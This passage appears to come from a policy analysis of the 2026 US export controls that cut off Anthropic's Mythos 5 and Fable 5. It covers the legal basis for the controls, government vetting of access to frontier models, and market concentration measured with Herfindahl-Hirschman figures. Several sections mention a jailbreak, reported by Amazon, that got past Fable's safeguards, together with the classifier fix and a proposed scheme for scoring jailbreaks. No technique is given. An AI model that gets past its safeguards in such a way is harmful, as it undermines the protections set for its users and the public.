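The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa is therefore a foreign person, but a German colleague with a green card is not. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would have missed the engineer, and her email address and credit card do not show her immigration status. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign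 employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### How access returned

Anthropic and the government held talks almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. In a bipartisan letter of 18 June, four Members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick for his legal basis, his evidence and the name of whoever would decide when access could return. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

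On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the listed organisations as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had a small number of known users, which makes it less surprising that it returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards.

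Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests.

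Lifting the controls did not fully restore access. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve anyone, but it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. It said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. A foreign power company in the programme could therefore still be waiting for the US government's agreement, even though the law no longer required it.

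### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

American export controls cover physical goods, software and "technology", roughly meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

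Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers behind the June letter. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this concern, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

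The government also relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil. This applies only if the company "releases" the technology to her. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so calling that a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch.

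BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The act would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The strength of the government's legal case depends on what exactly it wants to control:

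| What the government controls | Which foreigners it would stop | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Developers' foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Few, since weights are the clearest case of technology |
| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Users who ask for them | Officials must link the answers to items the export rules already cover |
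| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use as a service |

For models, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export rule, covered only copies of the weights, not conversations with a model. The June letter therefore went further in this respect than that rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded for stifling innovation.

Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a rival. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. Rozenshtein makes a better argument, that individual answers could count as controlled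 technology. But this supports controlling dangerous answers more than banning all foreign use, unless the safeguards are so poor that officials can't separate dangerous answers from the rest.

The Treasury could also use sanctions law to restrict access to models, as it already does for some cloud services to Russia. However, the relevant statute protects "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers.

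A court may never decide whether the controls were lawful. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a ruling. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, before the public could read the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, found the legal backing novel and uncertain. Harvard Law Review's assessment is more persuasive, mainly because it addresses the specific provisions that Lutnick cited.

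The letter also received less review than an ordinary licence application, which goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied basing the decision on a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. Anthropic had argued in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Mayer Brown makes the more modest suggestion that BIS publish the technical thresholds for a control, so that every developer could see whether it applied to them.

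### Choosing partners without an order

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

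Hostility to Anthropic may have been part of the reason for the June order. The company had quarrelled with the administration earlier in the year, when it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export controls. But hostility can't be the whole explanation, because the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. It may still explain why OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a letter threatening prosecution.

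In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. The White House had just launched a clearinghouse with the private sector to deal with software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026), summarising the same report, says that the clearinghouse, "Gold Eagle", would have authority to decide which partners get new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, says the government must already approve the partner lists of both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

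A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for AI releases. This does not directly contradict the report, because approving a release is different from approving a customer. A government could let OpenAI choose when to launch a model and still insist on seeing the list of early users. The White House also called participation voluntary, but Kessler said at the July hearing that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignored the voluntary process in the June executive order. After seeing Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, other developers will probably feel they have to comply with the next request.

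The administration finished its framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. It also did not say which models the framework would probably cover or when testing would start, and it classified the benchmark for deciding whether a model's hacking abilities are advanced enough for the framework to apply, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses worry American officials most.

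These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing customers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join the "trusted partner" programme, which offers access to advanced models before their public release, but that by September people outside the administration were confused about how it worked. Anthropic published its criteria for cyber access the following month, which shows that an organisation can publish criteria without telling attackers anything useful. Without public criteria, a bank in Milan can't tell whether it was refused because it is foreign, because its security is poor or because nobody has read its application.

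### Britain's place in the queue

The administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. It reportedly reversed this position in October.

The request concerned a government body that tests models, so it raised a different problem from ordinary customers' access. UK AISI had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, and its public reports are among the best evidence about what such models can do. If it receives a model only after the Americans have finished, it has less time to find a weakness before the public gets it, and may have to skip the slower tests. British ministers would meanwhile have to rely on the developer or Washington for an account of the risks.

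The US government has a reasonable interest in learning first what an American model can do, especially if the model could help foreign spies. But Britain doesn't need to wait, because UK AISI and CAISI could test American models together, as they did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. The reported decision to restore Britain's early access was therefore sensible, though access restored informally could be withdrawn the same way.

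### The argument for restricting foreigners

The government has never published a full argument for favouring American users. Lutnick's letters and choice of partners suggest one: the models can do serious damage, foreign access adds to the danger, American defenders should get the first chance to repair their systems, and the benefit outweighs the harm to allies.

The danger is clearest for Mythos 5. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had completed a simulated attack on a company network, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable. Fable's danger depends on how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also produced code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

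Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or CAISI could repeat the test. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only the flaws in the report. The same bypass might have worked on harder problems that weaker models could not solve. Anthropic answers that its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass let through some of these requests without giving access to dangerous abilities. It says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers have weakened its case, and officials have published no rebuttal.

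Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. Such a standard would also help governments, since Lutnick acted without any public measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action.

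The claim about foreigners is partly right. Foreign intelligence services have the money and patience to misuse a model on a large scale, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Anthropic's models for spying in 2025. Nationality is still a poor way to identify such users. A rule against all foreigners shuts out a Canadian hospital's security team while admitting an American ransomware gang, and it does little to stop a spy who opens an account through an American front company. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Controls may still delay it for a short time, which is enough to give defenders a head start.

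Most governments would put their own hospitals and power grids first if they could, and that is a reasonable aim. The June order, however, cut off American defenders along with everyone else, and even the infrastructure operators on Lutnick's list waited two weeks. The arrangement of 26 June served that aim much better because it gave those operators access before others. But American hospitals also run software from foreign suppliers, and they are safer if those suppliers can check their code too. The executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it. A preference for Americans that lasts about as long would be far easier to defend than one with no end date.

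The harm to allies is hard to estimate because nobody has published a count of the repairs that the shutdown delayed. If an organisation fixes half its remaining flaws every three months, as assumed earlier, a 19-day interruption would leave it with roughly 15% more unfixed flaws at any later date than it would otherwise have had, and a six-month exclusion would leave it with roughly four times as many. The June shutdown was therefore probably a modest setback for most defenders, but a slow or opaque partner programme could do much more harm.

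The loss of trust may have done more harm than the delays. CEPA describes anger in Europe and gains by Chinese competitors. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, soon warned that limits on access could undercut the president's own strategy for winning the AI race. The benefits of government control therefore outweigh the harms only when delays are short and rules are clear, which was mostly not the case in 2026.

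### Barring foreigners while similar weights are public

If the United States barred foreigners from using a hosted model while another American company published the weights of an equally capable one, a Canadian hospital could download the published model but could not use the hosted one.

American law seems to allow developers to publish model weights. The export rules exclude software already widely available to the public, an exception that Harvard Law Review links to the constitutional protection of free speech. The AI Diffusion Rule also exempted published weights.

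However, the ban would have almost no security benefit. A hostile intelligence service could use the published model without safeguards or monitoring. The ban would affect honest foreign customers most. Some customers would switch to the open model, where the developer could no longer detect misuse.

The policy makes more sense if the hosted model is clearly better than open ones. UK AISI estimated that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking. If so, restricting the best hosted model could deny attackers a useful tool for that long, but the restriction would become less valuable as open models caught up. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed for this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. Lutnick's letter is not known to have included such a test.

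Washington can't stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so one could argue that it should control what it can. This is a fair reason to restrict a model that is ahead of anything the Chinese have published, but not a model whose relevant abilities are already available elsewhere, which is what Anthropic said about the flaws in the Amazon report.

The difference in treatment also creates a bad incentive, because a company that needs permission to host a model for foreigners but not to publish it can reach them more easily by publishing. Anthropic probably could not have escaped the June order by posting Fable's weights online, since the upload itself might have been an illegal export, but a company that had not received such an order would not face that obstacle.

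A more consistent policy would compare every new American model with the best open one available. Any model well ahead in a dangerous ability would need the same review whether its developer planned to host or publish it, and any limits on hosted access would end once an open model caught up. The June executive order sets up only a voluntary framework for both hosted and published models. It does so even though published weights can never be taken back, whereas a government can restore a foreigner's hosted access in a day.

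## What is concentrated, and how it is measured

Officials who complained in 2026 about the power of a few AI suppliers had different concerns. At Evian, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke about depending less on a small number of AI providers, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. In December the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)). Dependence on a few companies and restrictions by governments need different remedies. Breaking up a supplier, for example, would not stop a government from restricting access, since the June order could still have covered both companies if a court had split Anthropic in two in May.

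### Four meanings of concentration

Competition authorities usually begin with market share, a firm's share of a service's users, sales or revenue. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, looks at AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It finds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market in May 2026.

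Control of inputs is different, because a company can dominate an input without selling any AI service that the public has heard of. Nvidia, for example, designs most of the chips on which other companies train their models. To offer an agent, a company needs a model, good data and enough computing power to run the model for its customers, according to the opinion cited above. Further back in the chain, it needs chips, electricity and skilled staff. *G7 France*, a publication for the Evian summit, warns of growing dependence on "critical, highly concentrated inputs".

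People also call AI concentrated because so few developers can build the most capable models. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for the view that the technology is concentrated in the United States and China. This describes where developers work, and it would still be true if customers were spread evenly among fifty developers in those two countries.

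The last thing that can be concentrated is the power to decide who gets access. A developer has this power over its own models, a cloud company has some of it over the developers that rent its computers, and a government can have it over both. Nobody's market share, chips or technical ability had changed before the US government issued the June order. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said in WTOP News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) that the episode showed how exposed other countries were. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke about the same kind of power at Evian when he told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

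These four things can change independently. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than any other model UK AISI had tested, but it had almost no market share because Anthropic gave it to only about 50 organisations. The lead on Epoch AI's capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Some of those changes may be noise, since the uncertainty in each model's score is larger than many of the leads. Even so, top scores too close to rank are hardly evidence that one company controls the highest capability.

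However, the lead passed among a small group of firms. A German bank might welcome the fact that no single company stays ahead for long, but the American government can still restrict whichever American company is leading at the time.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

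index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. One firm with 40% adds 1,600 to the index, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

Suppose seven developers sell AI models, two with 30% of the market, one with 20% and four with 5% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 900 + 900 + 400 + 4 × 25 = 2,300. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The result is a little over four, so a simple count of seven developers understates how concentrated the market is.

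Now suppose all seven rent their computers from the same three cloud companies, which have 60%, 25% and 15% of that business. The index for the cloud companies is 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450, equivalent to just over two equal firms. A customer who switches developers to avoid relying on a single supplier may still be using the same cloud company's machines.

The same sum can be calculated for governments, although competition authorities don't use it that way. If all three cloud providers are American, one government has authority over the whole layer.

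| Who could cut off the customer | Shares | Index | Equal-sized equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 30, 30, 20, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2,300 | 4.3 |
| Cloud companies | 60, 25, 15 | 4,450 | 2.2 |
| Governments with authority over the clouds | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

The bottom row exaggerates somewhat, because a government that can in theory stop a service still has to find a legal basis and may face a lawsuit, whereas a company can often just decline to renew a contract. But the table shows why a minister and a competition lawyer can disagree about how concentrated the same industry is.

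The index is mainly a tool for judging mergers. If firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, it rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² is *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. A merger of two of the 5% developers would add 50 points, while a merger of the two largest would add 1,800. The American merger guidelines of 2023 define a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points.

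The result depends heavily on how analysts define the market. Consumer chatbots, models for programmers and models that companies reach through an API may have quite different market leaders. The index also treats every firm as independent, which is often wrong in AI. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and rents it computers, but the basic calculation would count them as unconnected rivals.

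### Figures for 2025 and 2026

Calculating an index from the French authority's 84% requires knowing how the three firms divide it. At 28% each, they would contribute 2,352 to the index. If one had 70% and the others 7% each, they would contribute 4,998. BTW Media traces the 84% to Sensor Tower, a company best known for tracking app use, so the figure probably reflects the public's habits better than those of banks and hospitals that build a model into their own systems.

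The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These shares give a concentration index of at least 2,770. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so the exact ranking deserves some doubt. Its estimates for 2023 were 50% for OpenAI, 12% for Anthropic and 7% for Google, which give an index of at least 2,693. On these estimates, OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years and Anthropic overtook it, but spending remained highly concentrated.

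Cloud computing looks less concentrated, at least worldwide. Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, put Amazon at 29% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. Those shares contribute 1,410 points, and the many smaller companies add little. In Britain, however, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of customers' spending. All these figures include ordinary business such as storing files and hosting websites, so they are only a rough guide to who has thousands of AI chips to rent.

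Chips are more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest. Nvidia alone therefore adds more than 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Concentration is even higher by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its data in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their systems, so China's true share could be higher.

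| What is divided | Date | Largest shares | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | May 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, over 84% together | At least 2,352 |
| Companies' spending on language models | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
| Spending on cloud infrastructure | Third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,410 |
| AI computing power, by chip designer | January 2026 | Nvidia, over 60% | Over 3,600 |
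| AI supercomputers, by country | 2025 | United States 75%, China 15% | 5,850 |

The United States is the only G7 country in the table, and no companies from other G7 countries appear in it. Most members worry less about a company overcharging them than about every firm they could switch to being in the same foreign country.

### What the G7 competition authorities found

The G7's competition authorities have worked together on digital markets since 2019, and in 2021 they began a compendium of each authority's work on those markets. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, they adopted their first common position on the competitive risks of generative AI in Tokyo in November 2023.

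The G7 competition authorities went into more detail in Rome in October 2024. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the summit that produced their communiqué discussed concentrated control of crucial inputs, barriers to entry, firms dominant at several layers of the chain, and partnerships between digital giants and innovative newcomers. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Key takeaways from the G7 Competition Summit on Artificial Intelligence* lists the inputs whose foreclosure concerned the authorities: data, chips, cloud computing and storage, foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other products run) and talent. Foreclosing an input means keeping rivals from getting it on workable terms. For talent, the law firm mentions agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff.

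The communiqué set out the authorities' shared assessment of the problem and did not find that any company had broken the law. The American delegation represented the Biden administration and included Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, who spoke of learning from foreign enforcers to apply American antitrust law better. Her signature is therefore weak evidence of what the Trump administration would accept from foreign regulators of American companies.

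The next summit, in Ottawa, ended on 2 October 2025 and dealt more narrowly with companies that let software set their prices (Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025)). This matters for AI because pricing programs might learn to avoid undercutting each other without any person agreeing to it, but it has little to do with who controls frontier models.

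France brought the group back to key inputs into AI with a summit in Paris on 4 December 2026, hosted by the Autorité and the economy ministry's competition directorate, as announced in Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026) adds that government representatives attended as well as competition authorities. Including governments was sensible, because competition authorities can investigate cloud contracts but can't build power stations or change other departments' export rules.

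The list of inputs had also changed since 2024. In May the G7 digital ministers named energy, which is missing from Norton Rose Fulbright's 2024 list. The Autorité had published a study of AI's energy use in December 2025, which Mondaq describes as treating access to energy as a key factor in competition between AI companies. A developer with the money and the chips may still wait years for a grid connection, while a rival with an existing site can start at once. The ministers' examples did not include foundation models, which were on the 2024 list. Two weeks later, the June order made access to a model the most urgent input problem of the year.

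Such summits are useful mostly because they give officials a common idea of where to look when a new case arises. The OECD's Competition Committee has done similar groundwork by discussing data, then cloud services, then the markets where companies use AI (OECD).

### Agents as a route to customers

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has worked through the chain most systematically. Its *AI agents* sets out the sequence: an opinion on cloud computing in 2023, one on generative AI in 2024, the energy study, and the opinion on agents in July 2026.

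That last opinion is mostly about what happens after someone has built a good model. More and more, people start with agents when they look for information or want to buy something, and agents let them reach other companies' services without leaving the agent. The authority tested how two agents recommend products and cite their sources, using 550 shopping queries according to PPC Land.

An agent's maker can influence which hotel or shoe shop a user sees, and an agent that comes installed on a phone has a big advantage over one that the user has to find. If the agent also remembers years of conversations that the user can't take elsewhere, she has a reason to stay even when a better agent appears. According to BTW Media, the Autorité's opinion lists distribution, rankings, data portability and unequal technical integration as the possible sources of market power. The Autorité recommends trying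 existing EU rules before writing new ones. Its opinion is advisory and doesn't find that anyone broke the law.

This kind of concentration could grow even if models became interchangeable. If ten developers had equally good models, the companies that already supply people's phones, browsers or office software would probably still win most customers.

### Tied inputs

A company ties an input when customers who want it must also take another of the company's products, or find it very expensive not to. Nvidia's chips are the usual example. Developers program them with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and a team with years of CUDA code has to rewrite and test much of it before switching to another company's chips. The French authority raised this dependence in its June 2024 opinion, which Barennes and Belle discuss in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Competition*. French officials had already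 searched the premises of a company in the graphics card sector in September 2023.

Investment can create a similar tie between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on three partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The cloud companies also received equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, some consultation and control rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information.

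A hypothetical example shows why this attracts a cloud company. Suppose the company invests $1 billion in a developer that promises to spend $800 million of the money on the company's cloud services. If supplying those services costs the company $400 million, its net outlay is 1,000 − 800 + 400 = $600 million, for a stake that would cost an ordinary investor $1 billion. It can therefore outbid investors who have no cloud services to sell. The developer gets computing power it might not otherwise afford, but moving to another cloud becomes harder.

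FTC staff identified three possible harms from the partnerships: they could leave other developers with less computing power and fewer engineers, raise switching costs, and give the partners information that rivals don't have. Staff did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal.

Leading developers have since become less tied to any one supplier. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud in November 2025, which suggests it is not bound to Microsoft. In the same month Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Having several suppliers lets developers bargain for better terms. But the same few suppliers increasingly have a stake in more than one developer, which may make them less eager to see those developers compete hard.

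### Investments that work like mergers

Competition authorities can block a deal if they learn of it in time and it counts as a merger under their law. A company can sometimes get most of what it wants from a merger without making a purchase that meets the legal definition.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, including two of its three founders, and paid for a licence to its models. Inflection continued to exist, but without the people who had made it a competitor. That September the CMA decided that the deal was a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been too weak a rival for its loss to matter much. The European Commission and Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger. The Commission dropped the case after an EU court ruling removed the legal route national authorities had used to refer it, and the German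 authority found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the law to apply.

All three authorities therefore looked beyond the deal's form, but none stopped it. The CMA had a good reason. The other two cases ended for reasons unrelated to competition, and a deal involving a stronger start-up with few European customers could avoid being stopped in the same way.

Minority stakes are harder to assess because influence comes in degrees. The CMA spent more than a year on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that there was no merger to investigate. It thought Microsoft had materially influenced OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not gained control. A year earlier, the CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same handful of large technology companies. It would be unreasonable to treat each one as a takeover, but an authority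 that examines them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and miss their combined effect.

### Refusal of access

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI, and its users can choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought it in 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

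Competition economists usually ask whether a supplier can harm a rival by refusing to serve it, whether the supplier would gain from doing so, and whether customers would be worse off. OpenAI can refuse to serve a rival because it hosts its best models and controls the accounts.

Whether refusal pays depends on how many customers follow the supplier. Suppose OpenAI earns €2 a month from each person who uses its models through Cursor, and €10 from each person who uses OpenAI's own coding tool. If a share *d* of Cursor's users switch to that tool after the cut-off, OpenAI gains when

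10*d* > 2, or *d* > 20%

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor lowered that bar. Serving Cursor now also strengthens a company that competes with OpenAI in building models, so the €2 is worth less to OpenAI than before. OpenAI could also reasonably worry that a rival would use its models' answers for distillation, but a refusal with a defensible motive can still weaken a competitor.

The harm to customers is probably modest in this case. Cursor can offer other developers' models, its users can get OpenAI's models elsewhere, and OpenAI proposed about 11 weeks' notice. The harm would be much larger if Anthropic and Google also refused, because Cursor would have to rely on Grok, its own models and whatever open-weight models it could run.

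Something similar had happened in 2025. When OpenAI was reported to be buying Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. Windsurf complained that it got less than five days' notice. OpenAI's purchase fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and paid a reported $2.4 billion, mostly to license its technology, in a deal resembling the one with Inflection.

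Competition law gives limited help to a customer who is refused access. American courts rarely force a company to deal with a rival. EU law is somewhat stricter, but it mainly restrains dominant firms, and in its guidance the Commission considers dominance unlikely below a market share of 40%. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI had 27% of business spending, though a court might define the market differently.

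A dominant platform is a better target for competition enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's rules for WhatsApp. The rules stopped companies whose main product is an AI assistant from using WhatsApp's business tools to reach people, while Meta's own assistant stayed available. A start-up with a good assistant can still fail if it can't reach users.

The Cursor case also differs from the June order in ways that matter to allied governments. OpenAI refused to supply one competitor's product, whereas the order cut off all foreigners' access to two models. If a French hospital affected by such an order complained to a competition authority, the complaint would probably fail, because the supplier didn't choose to refuse and the authority has no jurisdiction over the US government.

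### Falling prices and short leads

Defenders of the industry can point to falling prices for a given level of ability as evidence that it doesn't behave like a cartel, since firms with a secure monopoly don't usually cut prices so steeply. Stanford's AI Index of 2025 compared models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a general knowledge test. The lowest price for such a model fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold.

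The best models have become cheaper much more slowly. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at its release in March 2023. GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $10 and $50. For a request with equal amounts of each, the price fell by a third in three and a half years. Astra can do far more than GPT-4 could, but recent models also tend to use many more tokens before they answer, so the cost of a whole task may not have fallen at all. The collapse in prices helps a town council summarising letters more than a power company that needs the best available model to check its defences.

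Low prices may also not last. Developers have spent large sums of investors' money to win customers, and a company that sells below cost today may plan to raise its prices once weaker rivals have left. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in prices comes from better technology and how much from subsidy, but a 280-fold fall is too large for subsidy to explain most of it.

The leader on Epoch AI's index has changed seventeen times, and Anthropic's share of business spending rose from 12% to 40% in Menlo Ventures' figures. Both show real competition among the leading developers. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so newcomers can reach the top, but it relied on billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, which also supplied its computers. This suggests that newcomers can overtake the leading developers more easily than they can avoid depending on the companies that own the computing power.

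Fast turnover among the leading developers is therefore a fairly strong argument against the claim that one developer controls the market or the highest capability. It is a weaker argument about chips, because Nvidia has kept the largest share through every change in which model leads. It has almost no bearing on the power to decide who gets access, because the US government has the same authority over American developers whichever of them is ahead. Published weights could weaken both the government's and the developers' power over access, provided that people outside the United States have the computers to run them.

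## Whether open models reduce concentration

In Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), 25 companies and other organisations urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. They argued that published weights let newcomers build on an advanced model without training their own, free customers from dependence on a single provider, and lower prices through competition.

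Many of the signatories would gain if this happened. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. But Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Signing a letter requires little of a company, so market evidence is a better guide.

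### Cheaper entry

A start-up that wants to sell a contract-checking tool rarely considers training its own model. Without open weights, it would rent a closed model through an API, which also costs little at first. Open weights help it mainly because the model is easier to adapt and harder for a supplier to withdraw.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness and price as separate variables in a mathematical model. A company that builds a product on another developer's AI model earns its revenue per unit of use minus the developer's fee. It also pays to adapt the AI model, which costs less when the model is more open. A closed developer can therefore attract start-ups by lowering its fee without opening anything. An open-weight model can still be expensive to build on if its licence charges for commercial use.

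*Beyond the Binary* cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. Some of those projects are probably coursework, and the count doesn't show how many became competing businesses. The paper also acknowledges that few studies measure the economic impact of open-weight models.

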